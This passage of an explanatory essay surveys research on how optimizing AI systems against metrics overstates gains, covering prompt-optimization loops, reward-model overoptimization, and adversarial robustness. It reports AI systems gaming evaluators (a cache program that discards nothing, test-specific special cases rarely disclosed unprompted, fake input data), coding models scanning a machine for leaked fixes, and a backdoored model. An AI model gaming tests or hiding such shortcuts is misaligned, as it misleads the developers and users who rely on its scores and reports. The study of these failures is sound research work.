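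In a small preliminary experiment on TREC, drawing 64 new items for each generation led the loop to adopt twice as many changes, but its true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Fresh items remove the lucky score that later versions have to beat, which may lead the loop to adopt more harmful changes. The comparison was repeated only three times, and the loops with fresh items also produced fewer valid versions per generation. Hu and Tang do not claim to have shown that lock-in causes the pattern.

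If lock-in is real, it also helps explain why these loops stay far from the majority vote's growth rate. The vote uses every score, while the loop keeps only the current winner and discards the small amounts of luck in rejected versions.

### Newer models and prompt optimizers

The problem persisted when Hu and Tang used a better model, Qwen3.5-4B, and had it improve an instruction that was already competent. Over eight runs on TREC with a 16-item selection set, the score on that set rose by 14.8 points while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5. With 256 items, the selection score rose by 6.0 points and held-out accuracy by 4.6. The researchers had planned only four of the eight runs in advance.

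They also tested two widely available programs that improve prompts automatically. GEPA uses a language model to analyze failures and write new instructions, building on earlier candidates that scored well. MIPROv2 uses a model to propose a set of instructions at the start and then searches among them. Both return the candidate with the best score on a validation set, which serves as the selection set. The table shows the results in percentage points. The prediction applies Hu and Tang's formula to a single choice from the final pool, as if the candidates had been created without using the scores.

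| Program and task | Measured gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Overstatement of gain, 16 items | Predicted overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement of gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 14.1 | −1.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 12.6 | 3.7 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 2.4 |

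With 16 items, the formula predicts too little error for GEPA and too much for MIPROv2. Hu and Tang note that GEPA builds its pool by selecting on the validation set, so some luck has accumulated before the final choice. One would expect this pattern from the difference between adaptive and fixed options, although the two programs also differ in other ways, including GEPA's much larger pool.

The results show that the gain measured on validation data can be more than twice the true gain, even when the true gain is large. They don't undermine GEPA's published performance, which its developers measured on separate test data.

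A larger validation set made the scores less inflated in both programs, but it improved the final prompt only for MIPROv2 on TREC, where the true gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. GEPA's true gain did not grow. With the same budget of scored items, GEPA could test about 91 candidates on 16 validation items but only 9 on 256, so the extra search with the smaller set may have made up for the noisier selection.

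Hu and Tang recommend that studies of such loops report held-out results, with their uncertainty, as well as the score used for selection. In their loops, scoring the starting instruction and a late one on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 items uses for selection. This removed the average bias in the measured gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so a useless change could still look good in a single estimate. Hu and Tang calculate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred unused items.

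## Directed search against a fixed metric fault

Suppose the firm shows each web page to so many visitors that the noise in its click rate is negligible, and its language model revises the most-clicked pages every day. Any remaining overstatement comes from faults in the metric, such as rewarding misleading headlines. This is adversarial Goodhart, and people commonly claim that its error grows faster than any other. Learning from scores can greatly speed up a search, but it also speeds up progress on the goal, so a fast-growing error does not by itself leave the firm with a worse page.

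### A search in 100 dimensions

Suppose a designer can adjust 100 features of a standard web page, such as headline length or button size. To keep redesigns comparable, the squares of the 100 changes must add up to one. Each redesign is then a direction in a 100-dimensional space with the standard page at its centre. Moving in the goal direction makes the page more valuable, while moving in the fault direction attracts worthless clicks. The two directions are perpendicular, so moving along one produces no movement along the other. Each can involve many features, and the designer doesn't know either direction.

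metric = movement in the goal direction + movement in the fault direction

The redesign halfway between the two directions moves 0.71 along each and gets the highest possible score, √2, or about 1.41.

A designer who tries redesigns at random approaches the best one very slowly, because in 100 dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. Half of all random redesigns lower the score, and most of the rest achieve less than a tenth of the maximum gain. The best of 1,000 achieves about 0.32 of the maximum. A single draw has about a 9 in 10^38 chance of reaching 0.9 of the maximum, so the designer would need about 10^37 draws to get that far.

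A designer who learns from the scores needs only 100 measurements, each made with a single feature changed. Each score shows how much that feature affects the metric, and changing all the features in proportion to their scores gives exactly the best redesign. A cruder search that makes small random changes and keeps those that raise the score would need more measurements, but probably hundreds rather than billions.

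| Search | Measurements | Share of highest score | Average true value | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Random | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Random | 1,000,000 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Random | About 10^37 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One feature at a time | 100 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With the same 100 measurements, the directed search produces four times as much overstatement as the random search. The difference depends heavily on the number of features. With only ten features, about 12,500 random draws would be enough to reach 0.9.

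The true value also rises fourfold, so the firm would rather have the last page than any of the others. Half of the score is error in every row, as it was when goal and noise had equal variances. With a perfect metric, the same search would have led to a page worth 1 instead of 0.71, but further search never makes the page worse. The speed doesn't depend on the error being a fault either, since adaptive search also inflated scores quickly when the error was noise in a finite test.

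### When more search lowers the true value

Search becomes useless or harmful only if something stops the true value from rising with the score. This can happen when quality has a limit. If the page cannot improve beyond some level but its headline can always become more misleading, all further gains in the score come from the fault. The firm then overestimates the page by more and more, though the page remains as good as before.

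The true value falls only if exploiting the metric's fault uses up something that quality needs. Suppose a designer has 12 hours for a page. One unit of quality takes two hours, one unit of gloss takes one hour, and the metric counts both equally. A designer who improves both at the same pace runs out of time with 4 units of each, for a score of 8 and a true value of 4. After that, the designer can raise the score only by moving hours from quality to gloss. Each hour moved removes half a unit of quality and adds one unit of gloss, so the search ends with 12 units of gloss and no quality. The score rises from 8 to 12 while the true value falls from 4 to zero.

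If quality took one hour per unit and gloss took two, the same search would end with 12 units of quality, the best page possible. A trade-off therefore does harm only if exploiting the fault raises the score faster than improving quality does. Blind selection would reach the same end points, but it would take more tries than a search that learns from the scores. When gloss is faster, a designer who tried enough random ways of dividing the 12 hours would eventually spend nearly all of them on gloss, and that page would score higher than the others.

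Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) made a general version of this argument for metrics that cover only some of the features that matter. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), they found that optimizing such a metric can be arbitrarily bad under certain assumptions. Neth's search that gave up all beauty for happiness is a small example of this.

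Karwowski and colleagues found a geometric reason why true value can rise and then fall. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. They describe each way of behaving by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible ways of behaving then form a solid with flat faces, and the goal and the metric are directions in that space. Inside the solid, moving in the metric's direction also makes progress on the goal as long as the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. Once the path reaches a face, it can only continue along it, and there the metric and the goal may point in opposite directions, as they did for the designer after the twelfth hour.

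In their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The researchers made each metric by blending the true reward with another random reward in varying proportions, so the figure does not estimate how often real metrics fail. It does show that steady improvement on a faulty metric is common, at least in these simple worlds.

### Optimizing against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed the true value of a very large number of answers, and paying people to judge them all would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold-standard" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and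 3 billion parameters. A small model's score served as the metric and the large model's score as the goal, so the researchers could calculate the overstatement after any amount of search.

They searched with best-of-n, drawing up to 60,000 answers per prompt from a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They also used reinforcement learning, which adjusted that model step by step so that its answers scored higher on the metric.

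To put both on one scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. The researchers defined d as the square root of the divergence and found that these curves fitted the true score, measured from the original model's average:

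best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The values of α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β the drag that grows with distance. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the drag grows more slowly and the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

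Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several. The one for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it when they had data only up to 1,000 answers and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

They read the two terms as different Goodhart effects. The true score eventually fell in the experiments, which the normal model can't explain because its true score always rises with the metric. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. On this reading, β measures the extremal effect, and α reflects the regressional effect, which makes the true score initially rise more slowly than the metric.

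This reading is plausible, but no experiment separated the two causes. The researchers also found no formula that fit the metric's own scores well, so the comparison of slopes is approximate. Larger reward models had a smaller β, as expected if they judge unusual answers better. Neither term is measurement noise, because a trained reward model scores an answer the same every time.

### Learning compared with best-of-n

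In these experiments, reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the true score and to degrade it. This is not what we would expect if directed search made a metric fault more damaging. Gao and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison, because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without adding selection pressure.

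The researchers consider the metric's score a better basis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, since both methods raise it directly. On that basis the two look similar. At the same metric score, reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between metric and true score, but its true score peaked at a higher level. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from the search but left the gap between metric and true score almost the same. These results come from one family of models and one simulated judge.

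*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) helps explain why the method matters less than one might expect. It proves that if the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method whose average divergence is at most K can raise the expected true value by more than σ√(2K). For best-of-n, K is a little less than ln n, so this limit is close to the familiar σ√(2 ln n). If errors among the original model's answers are also normally distributed, the same argument gives a similar limit on the error.

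Directed search therefore cannot extract more error, or more value, from a given divergence than this limit allows, but it can reach a large divergence with far fewer trials than best-of-n. In the example with 100 features, only one page in 10^37 achieves 0.9 of the highest score, a divergence of about 85. Best-of-n needs 10^37 draws to find such a page, while learning one feature at a time takes 100 measurements. Gao and colleagues saw the same contrast on a smaller scale. Divergence grew only with the logarithm of the number of answers in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning.

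In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge, Aouad and colleagues found that true performance grew in line with √K until it reached a second limit, set by the amount of preference data. The same law fitted both best-of-n and a method that shifts the generator's probabilities towards high-scoring answers.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how well different search methods find faults. The researchers took 32 real regulations that lawmakers or regulators had amended to close loopholes, removed the amendments, and built a simulation that scored strategies under the original rules. A language model proposed strategies without being told to look for loopholes. The researchers gave each search method the same total number of attempts and counted how many of the historical loopholes the model found with each.

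| Method | Loopholes found by the first strategy | Loopholes found by all strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 34% | 54% |
| Repeated prompting with feedback | 32% | 43% |
| Evolution of prompts | 43% | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44% | 61% |

Reinforcement learning found the most faults, but blind sampling found about as many as evolution and more than repeated prompting, so feedback does not guarantee finding more. The methods' scores could differ far more than the number of faults they found. In one simulation of social media engagement, reinforcement learning's highest score was roughly 25 times that of repeated prompting.

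During training and repeated prompting, Liu and colleagues banned each loophole once the model had used it, so the model had to look for others. Loopholes in an ordinary metric stay open, so a search that finds a high-scoring one can keep using it.

### Exploits in evolutionary program search

An evolutionary search for ways to reduce a language model's memory use found an exploit of this kind. As a language model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for every word or word fragment in a key-value cache, which for long texts can take up more memory than the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used evolution to write programs that decide which cache entries to discard. The metric was the model's accuracy on a set of reading tasks after a program had discarded most of the cache.

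In their longest completed run, the best program after 1,073 rounds scored 90.7. It combined three signals that the researchers already knew to work well, although the search had started from a different set. In round 1,264 a new program replaced it with a score of 95.6, about the accuracy of a model with its full cache. A small edit had removed the code that cuts a ranked list down to its top entries, so the program returned the whole list and discarded nothing. The evaluator checked accuracy but not how many entries the program had kept.

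The search did not keep the genuine solution. The extra 191 rounds raised the score by 5 points and ended with a program that did nothing useful. The researchers had marked the edited code as off limits, but the search software did not enforce the marking and its prompt did not mention it.

The same exploit had appeared in two of four earlier runs, where the best programs also scored 95.6. When the researchers restored the missing code and retested the programs, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The two programs had originally tied because a program that keeps every entry gets full marks however badly it ranks them. Once a search has found such an exploit, the metric no longer selects for quality. Poudel and colleagues now have the evaluator reject any program that keeps the wrong number of entries.

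Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve have had similar trouble. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with the system over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but in one experiment it produced a program that misled the evaluator by defining a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length". The interface included a second AI program that checked each evaluation function for known weaknesses before a run, but exploits remained common. One user said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. Users typically watched a trial run, closed the loopholes it revealed and started again. The exploits slowed their work, but several users still published new results. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), on a related system, likewise tells users to design an evaluator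 by hand that programs cannot exploit.

Such accounts reveal little about how often exploits occur, because people remember and pass on the most surprising ones. The same is true of the 26 stories in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describe AI systems finding unexpected solutions, both brilliant and useless. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) instead counts exploits in a single task. Its system, Vesper, uses coding agents, which are language models that can run and debug programs, to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A separate agent reads each new program and removes it if it exploits the evaluator.

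With the more capable of two OpenAI models, the checking agent flagged 16.6% of programs when the coding agents could consult a record of past attempts and 7.8% when they could not. With the cheaper model, it flagged none. When Ishibashi and colleagues switched the check off, the more capable model's top scores exceeded 10 billion. The best known packings have a sum of about 2.636, so valid improvements soon reach a limit, while exploiting the fault can keep raising the score with no obvious limit.

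Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that detecting exploits improved the search with the more capable model, but their results give this little support. In the runs without the check, they ignored every score above 3, and the best remaining packing scored 2.63599. With the check, the best packing scored the same in one condition and slightly less in the other. The evolutionary search evidently found excellent packings despite the exploits. A simple cut-off was enough because a sum of 3 was known to be impossible. Such a cut-off would not have caught the cache program, which scored 95.6, only a few points above a legitimate solution.

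### Evolution against independent sampling

In the 100-feature example, learning from scores was far better than random search, but real program search can be quite different. Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary methods on five tasks with independent sampling, in which a model writes each program from the task description alone. They measured usage in tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. An evolutionary method has to show the model earlier programs, so each of its attempts used nearly six times as many tokens as an independent one.

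At equal cost, the best evolved program scored at most 5% higher than the best independent sample in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and in one of these it scored no higher. Its lead was 23–28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem, where small changes to a good program kept raising its score. The comparison probably favours sampling somewhat, because the evolutionary runs were still improving when the researchers ran out of samples to compare them with.

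If learning from scores barely raises the metric, it cannot raise the error much either. A likely reason for the small difference is that the task description already guided the language model's samples, so even its first programs were close to good ones.

Evolution clearly multiplied exploits. The scheduling program that placed only 3 of 300 transactions gave one method an apparent fivefold advantage, which shrank to 2% once the researchers required programs to schedule every transaction. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs were all versions of this exploit, and over a third of all candidates reached its score. Under independent sampling, finding one exploit doesn't make another more likely, but an evolutionary method uses the exploit as material for the next round, so even a rare one can come to dominate the pool.

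Another task, finding a cheap plan for sending data across a network, had a similar weakness because the evaluator calculated the cost from network data that the program itself supplied. One winning program supplied false data, so the evaluator calculated only a fraction of the true cost. Rerunning the program gave the same low figure, and the researchers caught the false data only by comparing the program's network with the real one.

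### When the generator already aims at the metric

Training on a score builds this multiplication into the generator. Each training step makes high-scoring outputs more probable, and the change persists after training ends. The model can then produce an exploit in its first draft for a new task, before anyone has scored an output for that task.

This makes blind selection riskier than it looks. Suppose the firm asks for ten pages and keeps the one with the most clicks. If one page in 10,000 is an exploit, the chance that the ten include one is 0.1%. If months of training on click rates have raised the share to one page in ten, the chance is 65%. The selection is blind in both cases, but in the second, training had already searched for pages that get clicks, and the pool reflects the results. A firm that counts only the ten draws will greatly underestimate the selection pressure behind the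 winner. The same training may also have made the honest pages better, as it seems to have done for Meta's advertising texts.

Coding models are a natural place to look for this effect because developers often train them to pass tests. Typically, the developer takes an old version of a software project, describes a bug, and rewards the model if its fix passes hidden tests. If the developer leaves the later, official fix in the project's version history, a model that finds and copies it earns the full reward.

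*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether current models look for such answers even where there are none. The study ran each of nine models three times on each of 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including Linux. Gui had removed all later history, blocked the internet connection and allowed the models only to read files. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer. These attempts were rare on easy problems and usually began after an honest effort had stalled. A model would first search the project's history for later changes, then read the raw storage underneath it, and finally scan the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the project or the hidden tests.

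No model could have learned this behaviour from scores during the study, since none of the attempts succeeded. Gui regards it as a shortcut that the models acquired in earlier training environments where the answer had leaked. This is reasonable, but the study did not compare the models with versions that lacked such training. Some of the actions it counts are also ambiguous, because a programmer might list the installed packages for ordinary reasons. Whether copying the official repair counts as an exploit depends on the goal. A user who wants a working repair might be glad to have it, but a developer who wants to know how well the model can program learns nothing from it.

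Measuring how often models exploit tests is difficult when an honest solution can also pass. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built from programming problems, combines hidden tests, language-model judgements, checks for edited test files and human review to tell exploits from honest solutions. ImpossibleBench (2025), another benchmark, avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. As *EPISTEME* (2026) explains, its makers altered the tests so that they contradict the written task. In one set of 103 tasks, a single test requires a wrong result. In another 103, two tests require different results from the same input. A model that follows the written task will fail, and the right response is to report the faulty test. It can pass only by tampering with the tests or tailoring its program to the faulty one.

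*Truthgate* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on tasks of this kind. Cheating did not rise steadily with model strength, unlike in the circle-packing study, where the more capable of two models produced all the exploits. With so few models in each study, neither result establishes a general rule. Whenever a model cheated of its own accord, it wrote a special case into its program, such as returning the expected wrong answer for one particular input. The models almost never mentioned this unprompted, but they always admitted it when asked.

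The researchers then added a one-sentence notice to the task. They tried four versions, and each reduced cheating by Claude Sonnet by 64% to 95% on the same tasks, with no measurable loss of honest passes. The model's training was the same with and without the notice, so how often it games the test in a first draft depends on its instructions as well as its training. A rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore be several times too high or too low for another.

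## Which data reduce the error and which do not

In the self-improvement loops, where noise was the cause, a larger test set removed most of the overstatement. People often say that no amount of data would do the same for a metric fault. The argument has three premises:

1. A fault repeats on every measurement, so averaging does not remove it.
2. Ordinary options rarely contain exploits, so a sample of them is unlikely to reveal the fault.
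3. A search for high scores reaches exploits sooner than an audit does, an audit being a check of what some of the options are really worth.

Only the premise about repetition is true by definition. The other two depend on how common exploits are and on how the auditor chooses what to check. The argument also treats data as one thing, when the firm with the web pages could collect four kinds:

- repeat measurements, by showing the same pages to more visitors
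- labels on ordinary options, by picking pages at random and finding out what each is worth
- labels on search results, by doing the same for the pages that scored highest
- data on a different metric, such as the number of refund requests each page leads to

Here, a label is a judgement of an option's true value, or of something much closer to that value than the metric is. A label usually costs far more to obtain than a metric score.

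### More visitors can favour a misleading page

Suppose 99 of the firm's 100 pages are honest and have a true click rate of 2%. The other page misleads visitors. Its true click rate is 3%, but nobody who clicks stays as a customer. The table uses the normal approximation to the number of clicks.

| Visitors per page | Chance that the misleading page wins | Winner's average measured click rate | Winner's average value (honest page = 1) |
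|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24% | 3.7% | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 70% | 3.1% | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 3.0% | 0.00 |

With 500 visitors per page, chance affects the measured click rates so much that one of the 99 honest pages usually comes first. With 10,000, the firm measures every click rate accurately and almost always publishes the worst page, which has the highest true click rate.

More visitors can also help. Suppose instead that a page's score is the sum of goal, fault and noise, all independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The best of 1,000 pages then scores 5.61 on average, with each source contributing 1.87. If the firm measures every page nine times and averages the results, the noise contributes only 0.25, while the goal and the fault contribute 2.23 each. The overstatement falls from 3.74 to 2.48, and the firm gets a better page. But the fault adds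 more to the error than before, because with less noise, selection acts more strongly on both the goal and the fault, which persist across measurements.

### Looking for rare exploits

Suppose one page in 100,000 is an exploit. A firm that labels 10,000 randomly chosen pages has about a 90% chance of finding no exploits. It needs about 300,000 labels to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

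A blind search is no more likely to succeed on any given page, but it succeeds sooner because scores are cheap. If a score costs one cent and a label costs a dollar, the search covers 100 times as many pages for the same money. A directed search may need far fewer pages.

The auditor can also use the scores to choose which pages to label. If exploits outscore every honest page, the firm can score 300,000 pages and label only the top ten, with the same 95% chance of finding an exploit as if it had labeled them all. Ordinary samples do rarely contain exploits here, but that is only an argument against choosing the pages to label at random.

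### Programs that pass weak tests

Rerunning the same unit tests does little to reduce the error. One problem in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a solution that also converted each number to a whole number, so that 2.5 would become 2. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers, so rerunning them would not expose the mistake.

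Each model generated at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP, a similar set of problems. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the larger hidden test sets.

With enough attempts, a chooser has a program that passes the tests for nearly every problem, and accuracy then depends only on how often passing programs are correct. This is why unlimited attempts could not bring some weak models up to a strong model's level.

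Stroebl and colleagues also give a simple model, with figures estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta language model from 2024. In this simple model, 58% of problems are easy, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones. The chances below assume that all earlier attempts have failed the tests.

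| Attempt | Chance of accepting a correct program | Chance of accepting a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |

After two rejections the problem is almost certainly hard, so the third attempt is more likely to produce a wrong program that passes than a correct one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the chooser should stop after two attempts. With unlimited attempts, 72% of problems end with a correct program and 28% with a wrong one.

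Better tests would raise this ceiling. If they rejected 95% of wrong programs, unlimited attempts would produce a correct program for 89% of the problems. New test inputs amount to data on a different metric, because they check behaviour that the old inputs did not.

In the experiments with real programs, Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and deducted up to eight for a wrong one. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. When the penalty was low, the best number was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, whose wrong passes became more common only gradually. The researchers could not explain this difference. They used tests written by people, but in practice programmers would often have to rely on automatically generated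 tests, which might be worse.

### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

Models' solutions to mathematics problems are usually scored by whether the final answer matches the known one. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also had people read the solutions step by step. They counted a solution as a false positive if it reached the correct answer through a serious error, such as an unjustified assumption or two miscalculations that cancelled out.

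As the models sampled more solutions per problem, accuracy generally rose under both automatic and manual marking, but the gap between the two persisted. False positives were more common on harder problems. They particularly inflated pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N solutions has the correct answer. Under automatic marking, pass@N was far higher than best-of-N accuracy, but manual marking removed much of that difference.

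Extra sampling kept helping here, unlike resampling with a penalty for wrong programs, so the fault inflated the score without cancelling the gains. The fault doesn't matter to someone who needs only the number, even if the derivation is flawed. The study used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and no models that reason at length, so its error rates may not apply to current systems.

### Why more ordinary labels can reduce a fault

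Simulated experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model replaced human judges, provide evidence that more data helps. They trained a small reward model, fixed at 12 million parameters, on varying numbers of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, it judged answers hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher true scores and less over-optimization. The comparisons were between ordinary options, which the original model had written before any optimization.

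Training on four times as many distinct comparisons substantially improved the true score, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

Some faults in a trained metric probably begin as noise in its training data. Suppose that length has no bearing on quality. In 100 comparisons, the longer answer will win 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5. In one set it might win 57 times, and a reward model trained on that set could learn to reward length. This would be a metric fault, because the model would reward length every time it scored an answer. Rescoring the answers would therefore not remove the fault, but more training data would shrink it. In 10,000 comparisons, the longer answer's share of wins would have a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, so the model would be much less likely to learn the mistake.

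More data does not remove an error that the labels contain. Gao and colleagues could not observe this problem, because their large reward model both supplied the labels and defined the true value. They mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More labels from people who were fooled would have reinforced this behavior.

### Relabelling during the search

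Gao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if developers stopped at intervals, collected labels on the model's latest answers and trained a new reward model. Their formula for reinforcement learning was d × (α − β × ln d), where d is the distance from the original model. If the developers divide this distance into k equal rounds, each round adds (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) to the true score. The sum over all rounds is:

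true score = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

Relabelling therefore raises the true score by β × d × ln k. The researchers interpret β as a measure of the extremal effect and α as reflecting the regressional one, so on their interpretation new labels shrink the extremal effect but don't change the regressional one. People usually claim the reverse, but the two claims are compatible because the usual one concerns repeat measurements rather than new labels. Repeat measurements reduce noise, and the regressional term here contains no measurement noise.

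The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round and that the distances add together across rounds. The conclusion that relabelling leaves the regressional term unchanged therefore follows partly from these assumptions. The formula also implies that ten rounds can achieve ten times the best improvement of a single round. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds.

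*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested relabelling over four rounds with small models and a larger reward model as the judge. In the first round, the true score became negative once training had moved the model far from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive at similar distances. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four.

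Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but it also meant training on more data. A version that used only the latest labels gives a fairer comparison, because it had as many labels in the fourth round as in the first. It also avoided the collapse, which suggests that labels on search results helped more than the same number of labels on ordinary answers.

In these versions, the researchers restarted each round from the original model. Continuing from the previous round's model better fits the formula's assumption that distances add up. When Wolf and colleagues did that, the model did not recover from its earlier over-optimization, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. New labels can correct a metric but still leave a generator that has already learned to exploit the old one.

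### Searching for exploits on purpose

An auditor can also search for exploits directly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. In a simulated setting, this model found an exploit for every test prompt. Ordinary training against the same reward model, continued for three times as long as was useful, found one for about 8% of the prompts. The premise that search reaches exploits before an audit does was therefore false for this audit. Using the same method, they found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

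In each round, the researchers added about 1,000 of these exploits to the training data, automatically labelled as worse than ordinary answers. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. A model could then train against the improved reward model for three times as many steps before it began to exploit the scores. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit, with a language-model judge preferring models that had trained against the more robust scorers. Even when one attack fails, another kind of search might still find exploits.

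A more recent experiment shows that the choice of training examples can strongly affect whether training removes a fault. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, gave Qwen2.5 language models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour. Safety training that did not target the trigger failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five model sizes. The fault was in a generator rather than a metric, but the difficulty was the same, because examples without the trigger do not show the fault.

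### How much data robust image recognition needs

Researchers in image recognition have studied a similar problem for longer, in which an attacker looks for a tiny change to a picture that makes a classifier mislabel it. A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still be vulnerable to many such changes, as long as the altered pictures are a tiny share of its usual inputs.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that resisting adversarial attacks can take many more examples than classifying ordinary inputs accurately. In their main model, each class is a normally distributed cloud of points in d dimensions. A single labelled example is enough to classify 99% of ordinary points correctly. If an attacker may shift every coordinate slightly, any learning method needs on the order of √d examples, apart from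 a logarithmic factor. Each small photograph in the standard dataset CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55.

They also trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks. It correctly classified almost all attacked training pictures, but only 47% of attacked test pictures. But in another model, where every coordinate takes one of two values, a simple rounding step removed the need for extra data.

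Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, later constructed problems that require far more training data, with the amount growing exponentially with the number of dimensions. One faint feature always reveals the correct class, so ordinary learning is easy. But an attacker can erase that feature, and the others determine the class only through an arbitrary table. With 30 yes-or-no features, the table has about a billion entries, and a learner can only guess the ones it hasn't seen. On real images the effect was less extreme, but the amount of training data was still the main factor in robust accuracy.

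Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 300 million synthetic images to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 74%. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the attacks had changed an image so much that its original label no longer fit. Part of the remaining error therefore came from incorrect labels in the test.

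Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* and found that ten times as much training data was associated with a drop of only about 3 percentage points in the attackers' success rate. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Some models trained on carefully selected pictures did better than others trained on many more.

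*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can also make robustly trained models less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### The form of the claim that survives

Repeating measurements with the same metric does not reduce the error, but other data can. A label can correct a fault in the metric if the labelled option shows the fault and the person labelling it notices. Random samples meet this condition for common faults, such as a preference for long answers, but rarely for an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 options. Labels on options selected by the search meet it far more often, but they go out of date because the corrected metric ranks the options differently and may rank new exploits highest.

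Data on a second metric helps to the extent that its faults differ from those of the first, and repeat measurements of this second metric are useful again. Suppose that 20% of the people who click on an honest web page are still customers a month later. With 10,000 visitors, an honest page produces about 40 such customers and the misleading page produces none, so the difference is easy to see. With 500 visitors, an honest page produces two on average, and about 13% of honest pages would produce none by chance.

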